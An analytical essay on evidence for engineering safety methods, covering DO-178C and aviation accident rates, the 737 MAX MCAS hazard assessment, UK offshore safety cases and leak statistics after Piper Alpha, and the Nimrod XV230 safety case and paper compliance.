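The FAA accepts in its guidance that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible. Manufacturers instead follow a disciplined development process, which is stricter for software whose failure would be worse. The usual standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has 26 objectives for software whose failure would be minor and 71 for software whose failure would be catastrophic. The objectives include reviewing the requirements and testing every part of the code. Meeting them gives some reason to trust the software, but nobody has measured how much.

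### How much of the record belongs to hazard analysis

Boeing counts three fatal accidents to large jets in 33.1 million flights in 2025, or one per 11 million. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) gives almost the same rate. Both leave out the year's worst crash, Air India Flight 171, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet determined its cause. Including it raises the rate to about one per 8 million. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts propeller aircraft and gives one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025.

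Large jets are doing better than the billion-hour target requires. One system-related accident per 10 million hours would allow about eight a year at the 2025 level of flying. Boeing's regional tables put only five of the 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025 down mainly to failures of systems or engines. (The five seem to include only one of the two 737 MAX crashes, although the same function was behind both.)

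This doesn't show that hazard analysis deserves the credit. If it had been unusually effective, system failures should cause a smaller share of accidents than before. Their share was about a tenth when regulators worked out the target and is now about a sixth (five in 31). The numbers are small, the categories have changed and modern aircraft have many more systems, so I would not put much weight on the increase. But accidents from system failures seem to have fallen at about the same rate as accidents from other causes, most of which this kind of analysis does not address.

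We also can't tell from the timing of the decline in accidents whether hazard analysis caused it. The Flight Safety Foundation cites Boeing data showing that the fatal accident rate fell from more than 35 per million flights in 1959 to fewer than five in 1969, before the FAA's 1970 criteria. The 1959 figure is unreliable because there were few jet flights that year. The rate has since fallen another fiftyfold while manufacturers were doing hazard analysis, but almost everything else about flying was changing too.

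Airbus attributes the fall in accidents to regulation, training, safety culture and new cockpit technology. It reports 87 per cent fewer crashes in which an aircraft under control hits the ground among jets with electronic navigation displays and terrain warnings than among the generation before. In the next generation, computers stop the pilot from taking the aircraft beyond safe limits, and fatal losses of control are 91 per cent rarer. Airbus has an interest in stressing the technology, since its aircraft make 79 per cent of the newest generation's flights. But the last two generations both entered service after 1970, so the presence or absence of hazard analysis can't explain the difference between them.

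Hazard analysis may still have made the technology possible, because a regulator would be unlikely to let a computer overrule a pilot without evidence about what happens when the computer fails.

Regional differences in jet losses show how much safety depends on what happens after certification. From 2016 to 2025, airlines based in West and Central Africa lost 11.63 jets per million flights, compared with 0.19 for those based in North America, Central America and the Caribbean. The African figure rests on only six losses, and the aircraft may have been older. But certification can't explain a sixtyfold gap, because airlines everywhere fly the same types of aircraft. Maintenance, training, airports and air traffic control must account for much of it.

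### An unplanned experiment

In 2014, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway held a workshop on how to find out whether standards for safety-critical software work. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, they argue that relying on an untested standard is an experiment in which developers build the software first and learn later whether it was safe. If nobody collects the right data, the experiment is unplanned and probably won't show whether the standard works.

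They don't accept aviation's good record as proof that the standard works. Developers who follow it may write safe software because they are careful, and several people at the workshop thought the best teams would do just as well without it. A standard that worked for older aircraft may also fail for more complicated ones.

Fenton and Neil (1998) had already made this complaint in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*. They looked at more than 250 software standards and found no evidence that any was effective by their criteria. They were more worried that most standards were written in a way that made it impossible to determine whether they were effective.

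The workshop produced several ideas for studies. Researchers could compare the dangerous defects found after release in software built to different standards. They could also ask assessors to interpret the same requirement and check whether their interpretations agree, or plant errors in code and count how many a required review catches. The first study would need confidential company data, so Graydon and Holloway suggest a trusted intermediary to collect it and remove the names. For the experiments, employers could lend working engineers as volunteers.

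McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considered it infeasible to link standards to accident rates. He proposed checking whether a standard's stricter levels remove more uncertainty than its weaker ones. The check would start with a review by experts and, if the results looked promising, move on to students and company data.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, wanted to judge standards by how much confidence they justify that software contains no serious faults at all. Let p be the probability that it has none, and q the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have some. Then:

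chance of n flights without a failure = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

However large n becomes, the chance of n flights without a failure never falls below p, the chance that the program has no faults. A faulty program that fails once in 100,000 flights would have a 99 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 test flights, but almost no chance of getting through the 100 million or more that a successful type of airliner may make. If following the standard justifies 99 per cent confidence that there are no faults, the chance of 100 million flights without a failure is also about 99 per cent, a claim that testing alone could never support.

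Regulators also want protection in case there is a fault. Rushby and colleagues suggest that initial certification needs to justify confidence only in, say, the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure then supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

This is a good explanation of how certification could work, but it depends on where the 99 per cent comes from. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved programs they would expect ever to fail because of a particular kind of fault, and checking how many programs in service have never failed that way. Even 99 per cent may be too low, since the chance that all 20 such programs on an aircraft were free of faults would be only 82 per cent.

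Strigini and others have since developed the mathematics of building confidence in stages. I know of no published study that has asked certifiers the question or compared defects across standards as the workshop proposed, though companies may have done such work privately.

### What went wrong on the 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were 737 MAXs, a version of the 737 with larger engines mounted further forward. At steep angles to the oncoming air, the new engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down.

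MCAS read the angle from one sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The software did what Boeing had specified. Graydon and Holloway had pointed out this weakness in software standards. DO-178C covers whether a program meets its requirements, but others have to make sure that the requirements are safe.

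According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing's functional hazard assessment classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". That rating allowed one such activation per 100,000 flight hours, or 12 a year for a fleet of 400 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. A "catastrophic" rating would have allowed the same fleet one in about 800 years and ruled out reliance on a single sensor.

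MCAS is known to have misfired on three flights before regulators grounded the fleet, which had flown well over a million hours by then. That rate is within the limit for a major failure, so the sensors were reliable enough for the severity class Boeing had chosen, but Boeing should have chosen a more severe class. On the first of these flights, the day before the Lion Air crash, the crew had an extra pilot in the cockpit and switched off the motor that moves the tail. The other two crews did not regain control, and their planes crashed.

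Boeing rated the hazard "major" because it assumed, based on FAA guidance, that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it in about four seconds. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but the NTSB found that it had not simulated the faulty sensor. The accident crews had to deal with the tail movement while the sensor's bad reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. Indonesian investigators found that the crews of both Lion Air flights took about eight seconds to respond.

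MCAS also became more powerful during development. Originally it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when a second measurement showed that the aircraft was in a hard manoeuvre. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the requirement for the second measurement. MCAS could act again after the pilot had corrected it, so the total movement could be much larger. The FAA later told *The New York Times* that the change had not required a new safety assessment because it did not affect what was considered the most critical phase of flight. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change.

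### Did the method fail, or did Boeing fail to apply it?

There is a strong case that Boeing applied the method badly. Asking what happens if the sensor reads too high is a routine part of FMEA, and the failure resembles the one in the solvent tank, where one sensor disabled both the valve and the alarm. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. A US House committee emphasized both in its 2020 report, which also blamed commercial pressure and weak oversight by the FAA. An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA for evaluation as a complete function.

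On this reading, people at Boeing found the hazard and the company failed to act on it. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force at the time, stated that single failures should not prevent safe flight and landing. Boeing's fix was also simple. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too steep, and can't overpower the pilot.

The first evidence against the method is the Indonesian investigators' final report, which concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong but consistent with the industry's guidelines, and that the single sensor met the certification requirements under those assumptions. If so, a company could follow the procedure and still get a dangerous answer. Every step after the functional hazard assessment depends on the severity class, which can depend on a guess about how people will behave in an emergency.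 The analysis has no good way of calculating that behaviour, and the FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on pilot error. Its 2024 guidance lets analysts assume that pilots will succeed if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive.

I think each explanation is right about a different part of the failure. Boeing had enough information to question the single sensor, and better use of the existing methods would probably have led it to add a second. The four-second assumption was a fault in the method as the whole industry practised it, so another company might well have made the same mistake. The procedure was also easy to misuse, because a manufacturer saves money by choosing a lower hazard class and a later design change did not automatically trigger a review of that choice. An STPA team might have asked when a nose-down command would be dangerous, but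 it could have made the same assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

A formal calculation made after the first crash did not prevent the second. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a correction, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet expected to reach about 4,800 aircraft. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed three months later, when fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service.

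The rules have improved slowly since then. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) cites a 2014 NTSB recommendation that certification engineers make sure manufacturers justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA's new guidance, which is based on this rule, covers the recommendation. It also carries out a 2020 instruction from Congress to have manufacturers document how quickly they expect pilots to respond. Analysts are now supposed to consider what happens if the pilots respond late or not at all.

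## Offshore safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster

Since the end of 1995 it has been illegal to run an oil or gas installation in British waters unless the regulator has accepted a safety case for it. Offshore disasters are too rare to show whether this law works. But leaks of oil and gas, which can start a disaster, happen more than once a week, and operators have to report them, so researchers can count leaks instead.

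### The fire and the 1992 regulations

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a large North Sea platform, restarted a pump after maintenance. According to Offshore Technology, an industry news site, a poor handover between shifts had left them unaware that a pipe had only a temporary seal and no safety valve. Gas escaped and ignited, and firewalls built to hold back burning oil failed. The fire destroyed the platform and killed 167 people.

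British offshore law at the time set detailed technical rules. According to *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, companies checked that they met the rules and had little reason to study the particular dangers of their own platforms. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for every installation. Responsibility for offshore safety also passed from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The Safety Case Regulations followed in 1992 and gave operators of existing installations until 30 November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted.

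The operator must show that it has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. It must also show that its management system can keep them there and that someone audits that system. Much of its evidence comes from HAZOPs and from risk calculations like those for nuclear reactors.

HSE's specialists then look for weaknesses and send the operator "issue notes". By March 1995 they had sent 13 about problems that the operator had to solve before acceptance and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Some notes had large effects. One floating platform got six new mooring lines. The owner of a drilling rig withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain after HSE questioned whether the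 risks to the crew were tolerable.

These were exceptions. In the sample of safety cases that HSE analysed, about 10 per cent of the notes led to a tangible safety improvement. In response to the rest, the operator clarified its argument or sent more information. HSE points out that the notes could understate the review's effect, because operators who expect a tough review may fix problems before they submit. That is plausible, but HSE could not measure it.

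### The regulator's first evaluation

HSE's 1995 evaluation drew on five studies, three of them by researchers at the University of Aberdeen. The researchers interviewed 78 managers from 25 companies and collected questionnaires from 1,102 offshore workers, most of whom filled them in at heliports while waiting for flights.

Most managers supported the regulations, although many complained about paperwork. Among the workers, 72 per cent said the requirement made them more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks. But almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, which is nearly the opposite of what Cullen intended.

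The researchers also asked companies what had changed how they managed safety. Nine of the 21 operators and rig owners said the safety case regulations had influenced them directly. Ten of the other 12 mainly credited Cullen's report. By the end of 1995 the industry had spent or committed £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion on safety improvements after the disaster. The researchers attributed just over half of this to the regulations, and that share comes to about £6 million for each of the 216 existing installations.

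The evaluation's most striking figure is a 70 per cent fall in the calculated risk of death. HSE took it from 13 safety cases in which operators had estimated the risk before and after their planned improvements. Their combined estimates were four deaths a year before and 1.19 after. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction, but the risk on the other ten would also have fallen by about half.

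Both figures were estimates, not counts of actual deaths, and the operators produced them in documents meant to persuade HSE to let them keep operating. The "before" figure also looks too high. The 13 installations employed about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so four deaths a year among them would correspond to 50 a year across the industry, or a Piper Alpha every three or four years. Britain has had only one. The sample may have included more than its share of dangerous platforms, which would explain part of the gap.

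HSE argues that many of the errors in such calculations cancel out when comparing the estimates from before and after. But giving too much credit to the planned improvements would not cancel out. HSE also wrote that the reduction was probably due to several influences, and that only the later record could show how far risk had fallen.

### Forty per cent fewer leaks

Acheampong and his colleagues at the University of Aberdeen examined part of that later record, the leaks between 1995 and 2011. They counted only leaks from the production process, leaving out spills of substances such as diesel and lubricating oil. They sorted installations into groups by type, sea area, water depth and age, and modelled the number of leaks in each group each year:

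ln(expected leaks) = a + b × year + controls + ln(number of installations)

The last term makes the model estimate leaks *per installation*, so that closing a platform does not look like an improvement in safety. The controls allow for differences between groups of installations. For example, installations in more than 100 metres of water had 70 per cent more leaks than those in shallower water, and installations between 10 and 20 years old had about 40 per cent more than the newest ones. The coefficient b measures the remaining trend, and e^b was 0.968, which means that leaks per installation fell by 3.2 per cent a year.

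Over the 16 years from 1995 to 2011 this adds up to a substantial fall:

0.968^16 ≈ 0.59, or about 41 per cent fewer leaks per installation

(The paper itself also gives a fall of 21 per cent, but this seems to come from misreading an estimate of 0.21 fewer leaks a year as a percentage.)

The 3.2 per cent figure comes from a Poisson model, which assumes that counts vary only as much as independent random events would. The real counts varied almost four times as much. Acheampong and colleagues therefore also fitted a negative binomial model, which allows for the extra variation, and found a fall of 3.6 per cent a year. That would be a fall of 44 per cent over the whole period, with a margin of error from about 10 to 66 per cent.

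The result also depends on what else is in the model. When the researchers added the oil price, the trend in the Poisson model shrank to 0.8 per cent a year and was no longer statistically significant. When they also added production, leaks appeared to rise slightly, but this trend was not significant either. The oil price rose for much of the period, so a model can't easily separate its effect from a trend over time, and these results don't show that the price caused the fall in leaks.

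The timing is a bigger problem for the safety case explanation. The researchers also estimated each year separately, with the same controls:

| Year | Leaks per installation, compared with 1995 |
| --- | --- |
| 1996 to 2004 | between 5% lower and 8% higher |
| 2005 | 10% lower |
| 2006 | 26% lower |
| 2007 | 30% lower |
| 2008 | 42% lower |
| 2009 | 40% lower |
| 2010 | 41% lower |

(For 2011 the estimate is almost five times the 1995 level, which is hard to believe and probably reflects a fault in the data.)

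These yearly estimates are rough, but they don't look like a steady decline. Leaks stayed level for almost a decade after every installation had an accepted safety case, then fell by about 40 per cent in four years. The main benefit of safety cases may have come before 1995, while operators were rebuilding their platforms to pass the first review, but the series starts too late to show this. If so, the later fall must have some other explanation, such as the revised regulations of 2005 or the targets HSE had set for reducing the more serious leaks.

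Even the fall is less certain than the table suggests. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008*, a summary of research it had commissioned, reports that the more serious leaks had been increasing in recent years, but Acheampong and colleagues describe the same categories as declining consistently.

### No platform without a safety case

If leaks did fall by 40 per cent, it would still be hard to say why. The law applied to every installation, so there was no comparison group without safety cases. The leak records that the Aberdeen researchers used begin in 1992, four years after the fire, and operators had already made many changes by then.

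Other new rules introduced at about the same time required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, gave workers elected safety representatives, and covered fire protection and well design. The researchers had no data on how much operators spent on maintenance or how HSE chose which platforms to inspect, and both could easily affect leaks. They conclude that the decline reflects the commitment of companies and the regulator "in line with the principles underlying the Safety Case regime". This explanation is an interpretation, because their model measures only the decline during that regime.

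HSE had one chance to compare platforms with and without accepted safety cases. It could not assess all 216 cases at once, and by March 1995 it had accepted 89 while the rest waited. If it had chosen the order at random, researchers could have compared leaks on the two groups of platforms. With groups of equal size, detecting a fall of a third would have taken about 200 leaks in total, roughly a year's worth at the time. Operators still in the queue had already submitted their safety cases and begun some of the work, which would have reduced the difference between the groups, but the comparison would still have been better evidence than a trend. Researchers have been able to use comparison groups for American juice producers and chemical plants.

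Researchers could also compare countries. Norway would be especially useful because, like Britain, it sets goals instead of detailed technical rules, but it doesn't make operators get a safety case accepted. The studies that Acheampong and colleagues cite do not make this comparison. Research in Norway has found more leaks on platforms where workers rate the safety climate as worse, and research in the Gulf of Mexico has found more incidents in deeper water, but each compares platforms under one country's rules. A direct comparison would also face the problem that Leveson raised about British and American rigs, which is that the number of inspectors differs as well as the rules.

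### The largest leaks

HSE classes leaks as minor, significant or major by how dangerous they could have been. In 2018, shortly before the thirtieth anniversary of Piper Alpha, it wrote to every operator of a production platform in the British North Sea. JPT's *Offshore Industry Has Come 'Perilously Close to Disaster'* quotes Chris Flint, HSE's director of energy, as saying that several recent major leaks had come close to disaster. The total number of leaks fell from 186 in 2010 to 81 in 2014, then rose to 101 in 2016.

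Howard Harte, who managed offshore operations at HSE, told Offshore Technology that minor leaks were falling, and significant ones to some extent, but that major leaks were "not showing any discernible reduction". The article gives two major leaks for 2008 and one for 2016. Counts this small would look similar whether the risk had halved or not changed. Over a longer period, major leaks fell from an average of 19 a year in the late 1990s to fewer than four by 2012, according to Acheampong and colleagues.

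Harte also said that minor leaks come mostly from failed hardware, such as a pipe that corrodes faster than expected, while major leaks come more often from the way people work, such as following out-of-date procedures or lacking competence. The bad handover on Piper Alpha was a failure in the way people worked. If Harte is right, an operator could halve its total leaks by replacing pipes and still be about as likely to have a disaster. Most of the leaks in the Aberdeen study were minor or significant, so its 41 per cent figure doesn't show that the risk of another Piper Alpha fell by 41 per cent.

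More recent figures for major leaks are better. OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025), from the offshore industry's trade body, reports that 2024 was the fifth year in a row without one. The provisional counts since 2023 are:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Significant | 21 | 27 | 19 |
| Minor | 64 | 65 | 48 |
| Total | 85 | 92 | 67 |
| Total without leaks reported only under EU-derived rules | 62 | 62 | 56 |

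The figures for 2023 come from OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2024 Q4* (2025) and the others from OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026). Most of the drop from 92 to 67 is in leaks that operators report only under rules derived from a European directive, many of them spills of lubricating or hydraulic oil. Without this category, the count fell from 62 to 56, which could easily be chance.

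Six years without a major leak is harder to put down to luck. If such leaks had continued at even one a year, the chance of going six years without one would be about 1 in 400. But part of the improvement may come from how HSE classifies leaks. HSE (2025) told a meeting with industry and unions that some significant gas leaks in 2024 had been downgraded because of where they happened or how likely they were to escalate. A leak of almost seven tonnes of gas from a platform in May 2025 is classified as minor.

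The run ended in February 2026 with a major leak of half a tonne of hydraulic oil on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) lists 17 leaks in the first three months of the year, of which this was the only major one.

Safety cases probably did not cause the drop in major leaks after 2018, since operators had been writing them for 25 years by then. HSE Review's *Offshore industry engaging "on an unprecedented level," says UK HSE* describes leadership principles that the industry developed after HSE raised its concerns that year. HSE then inspected 13 operators against those principles. The article credits this programme with major safety improvements, again without a comparison group.

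### An official review and a thousand pages

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the European Union adopted a directive based largely on the British system. Britain rewrote its regulations in 2015 to match, and the new regulations required the government to review them by July 2020. One question for the review was whether the risk of major offshore accidents had fallen.

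*Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019) found the offshore safety regime "fit for purpose" on the basis of opinion surveys. Burger asked companies, safety representatives and HSE's own inspectors whether a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards. Of those who answered, 20 of 21 company respondents, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors agreed. The review did not use HSE's leak figures, although HSE had been collecting them for more than 25 years and had warned the industry about them the year before.

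People who work with a system every day know things about it that statistics miss, but these respondents had built their careers around safety cases, and few would have had much experience of anything else. Their criticisms are therefore more informative than their praise. Only six of 21 company respondents thought the 2015 changes had improved safety or environmental protection, and eight disagreed. Some safety cases had grown to more than 1,000 pages. Companies said the length put workers off reading them, and one safety representative called the result "the illusion of safety".

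Thompson and Taylor, two consultants in Aberdeen, make the same complaint from inside the business in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018). They ask whether documents of more than 800 pages reduce risk or just keep consultants in well-paid jobs. The number of separate safety case regulations grew from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015. A safety case has to contain everything a reader needs to check it, so each HSE specialist wants enough detail on their own subject. The requirements even cover things that have little to do with explosions, such as windows and washbasins.

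Cullen wanted companies to think about their own hazards instead of checking off rules written by others. Thompson and Taylor believe that many companies now treat the safety case itself as a checklist. They would keep the system, but suggest a short version for the people on the platform, with technical details in a database for specialists. They also say it is widely accepted that writing a safety case during design reduces the risk of major accidents, but they offer no evidence for this.

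HSE's 1995 evaluation found that some operators submitted their design safety cases too late for HSE's comments to have much effect on the design. HSE attributed this partly to how detailed the documents were, since engineers can't describe details they haven't settled yet. A more detailed safety case may therefore be easier to check but less likely to influence the design.

### The document and the regime around it

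None of this shows that the British regime failed. Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in the 38 years since, and serious leaks have become much rarer. HSE put the number of major and significant leaks at 113 in 2001/02 and 19 in 2025. There are fewer platforms now and the reporting rules have changed, but those differences are unlikely to explain a fall of more than 80 per cent.

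The safety case document shares the credit with the rest of the system, though. HSE can shut a platform by refusing to accept its safety case. Its specialists can tell a weak argument from a strong one, and it uses each safety case to plan inspections of that platform. Operators have to report leaks, so HSE could see in 2018 that progress had stalled. The managers interviewed in 1995 generally thought that changes in management had done more for safety than the technical repairs prompted by the safety cases.

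The system may depend on the safety case, because it gives inspectors something to inspect against and managers a reason to think through their hazards. But good inspectors with a list of leaks might have achieved much the same without it. The British data can't separate these explanations, because operators have always had the safety case and the inspectors together. The North Sea record therefore provides very little evidence about whether requiring safety cases would work if a government did not pay for the inspectors.

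## The Nimrod safety case and the problem of paper compliance

British military aircraft have needed safety cases since September 2002, but at first no separate regulator with HSE's powers reviewed them. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) team that looked after the Nimrod reconnaissance fleet both completed and approved the aircraft's safety case. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board.

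The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to find out why. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is probably the best-known account of paper compliance, in which an organisation produces the required safety documents without making the system safer.

### Fuel beside a hot pipe

XV230 refuelled in the air on its last flight. Eleven minutes later the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an account by the safety consultancy Aerossurance. Within a minute the fire had burned through the pressurised hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar and sent a mayday, but radio contact ended five minutes after the first warning. The fire was in a compartment the crew could not reach, so they had no chance of fighting it.

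Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a relief valve during the refuelling, run back along the fuselage and got into a compartment with a pipe that carried very hot air. The next most likely source was a leaking fuel coupling inside the compartment. According to the review's summary, the hazard had built up over 20 years. The manufacturers fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, a cooling system that used its air in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

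The Military Aviation Authority, Britain's military air safety regulator, points out in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that if the fuel did overflow, the valve and the pipe both worked as designed. An FMEA that covered only how each part could fail might have missed this hazard, which is the kind Leveson designed STPA to find. But finding it didn't require a new method, because earlier flights had already shown that fuel could come out of this valve during refuelling and get back into the fuselage further aft.

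### Three organisations approve the work

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the MOD's Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took four years and cost about £400,000.

BAE Systems listed the hot pipe as Hazard H73, so the formal search did find part of the problem. But the company left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and H73 was both. The review's summary describes how each organisation then approved the work:

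- At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job. It deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.
- QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
- The MOD team had put a fairly junior person in charge. It did not read the reports carefully either, and signed. When it later dealt with the open hazards, it rated H73 "tolerable".

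George Baber, who led the MOD team, later said the team had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable". Army Technology reports that he thought the grade should have been higher, which would have led to further action.

The safety case also contained errors that the people who flew or serviced the aircraft could have corrected. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists several:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
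| --- | --- |
| The compartment has a fire detection and suppression system | It had neither |
| The hot pipe is in use only while the engines start | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation keeps the outside of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was a leak about once a fortnight |

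A leak a fortnight is 26 a year. At one leak per million flying hours, the fleet would have had to fly 26 million hours a year, a third of what all the world's large jets flew in 2025. The rate may have been meant for each coupling separately, but even if an aircraft had 500 couplings, 26 leaks would take 52,000 flying hours, or six Nimrods flying day and night all year.

Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped write the safety case, and few people there knew it existed. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester.

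Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 16 years old when the safety case was finished, and the RAF had started using the fleet much more heavily only in the late 1990s. If the Nimrods had flown 10,000 hours a year since 1989, then by the rule of three, 160,000 hours without such a fire would show only that the rate was probably below one in 53,000 hours.

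Budget cuts mattered too. In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, Haddon-Cave says the MOD's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years. In 1998 a review team warned that falling resources and rising demands could make the Nimrod fleet unsafe, but officials dismissed some of its concerns as "crew-room level, emotive comment". One former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that people once had to be on top of airworthiness to get promoted, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budget.

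Haddon-Cave wrote that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This is plausible, because at least one remedy was simple. The RAF suspended air-to-air refuelling of Nimrods after another had a major fuel leak in November 2007, FlightGlobal reported. But the MOD was short of money and fighting two wars, and it would still have had to act on a correct finding. When a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, the MOD did not treat it as the "wake up call" Haddon-Cave thought it should have been, so it might have ignored an accurate safety case as well.

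### Keeping the safety case under another name

Haddon-Cave found twelve common faults in military safety cases. Many of the cases were far too long, partly so that consultants could justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Some consultants had never seen the aircraft they were writing about. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process but not whether the contents were right.

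Even so, the review did not call for the MOD to abolish safety cases. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave called them "invaluable" when people use them properly. The review recommended that the MOD:

- write them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft
- keep one concise document for each type of aircraft, backed by a single register of risks
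- rename them "risk cases", to make clear that they are about managing risk and not assuming safety.

The new name was consistent with advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York. They thought a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, and show where they are not, rather than argue that the system is safe.

The government accepted the need for a new regulator, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009), and the Military Aviation Authority started work in April 2010. The new name for safety cases did not last. The authority's current manual still uses the old term, defining a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that an aircraft and its supporting systems are safe. In the manual, the authority also says that too many safety cases are well-intentioned but just store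 evidence without an argument connecting it. It commissioned research into the problem, which was reported in 2016, so at least one of the old faults persisted for several years after the review.

People had also made these complaints before 2009. Lord Cullen, who had recommended offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha, led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. As Haddon-Cave recounts, one railway inspector told that inquiry that safety cases written by outside consultants were "completely ineffective", and a former inspector said auditors tended to "chase paper trails". The same faults have turned up on railways, military aircraft and oil platforms, which suggests they have general causes.

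### Why organisations produce such paper

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, separate the activities people carry out in the name of safety from the prevention of injuries. They call the activities "safety work" and divide them into four kinds:

- Social: people show each other that they care, for example by opening a meeting with a short story about safety.
- Demonstrated: a company shows outsiders that it is safe, for example by sending a regulator a safety case.
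- Administrative: staff run the safety management system, for example by updating a list of hazards.
- Physical: someone changes the workplace, for example by fitting a second sensor to the solvent tank.

Only physical safety work changes the danger directly. The other kinds can help only if they eventually lead someone to change something. Rae and Provan argue that evidence of safety work takes the place of evidence that people are safe, because safety is hard to measure. They also think some of this work is necessary even if it prevents no injuries, since a company that could not reassure its customers and regulators would have to close.

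The 2019 paper presents a theoretical model, which Provan and Rae illustrated with examples from working life in a talk to Australian safety inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020). In one example, crews have to fill in a form about the hazards of each job. The apprentice fills it in alone in the truck while the others set up, and then everyone initials it. Provan and Rae had also seen supervisors go from spending all day with their teams to doing paperwork for half of it. These stories are believable and come from people who study workplaces, but they don't show how common such behaviour is or whether it causes injuries.

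Provan and Rae told the inspectors that demanding a written risk assessment does damage if there is no evidence that it improves how people manage risk. They are right that filling in a form takes time away from other things. But the same argument would also apply to their preferred alternative of spending more time watching and supporting everyday work, because Rae acknowledges that the evidence for it is no better.

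Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, are concerned with checks that give people confidence without justifying it. A check is informative only if it would probably have come out differently for a dangerous system. Suppose one design in ten is dangerous, and reviewers approve 99 per cent of the safe designs and 95 per cent of the dangerous ones. The share of approved designs that are dangerous is then

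0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.096

Approval reduces the chance of danger only from 10 per cent to 9.6 per cent. If the reviewers approved only 20 per cent of the dangerous designs, the chance would fall to 2.2 per cent. QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod safety case was even weaker evidence of safety than the first kind of approval, because someone who has not read a report will sign it whatever it contains.

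Rae and Alexander draw on historical cases, which they can identify only with hindsight. But a manager can use the idea in advance by asking, before commissioning a review, what result would stop the project. If nobody can think of one, the review is probably not worth its cost.

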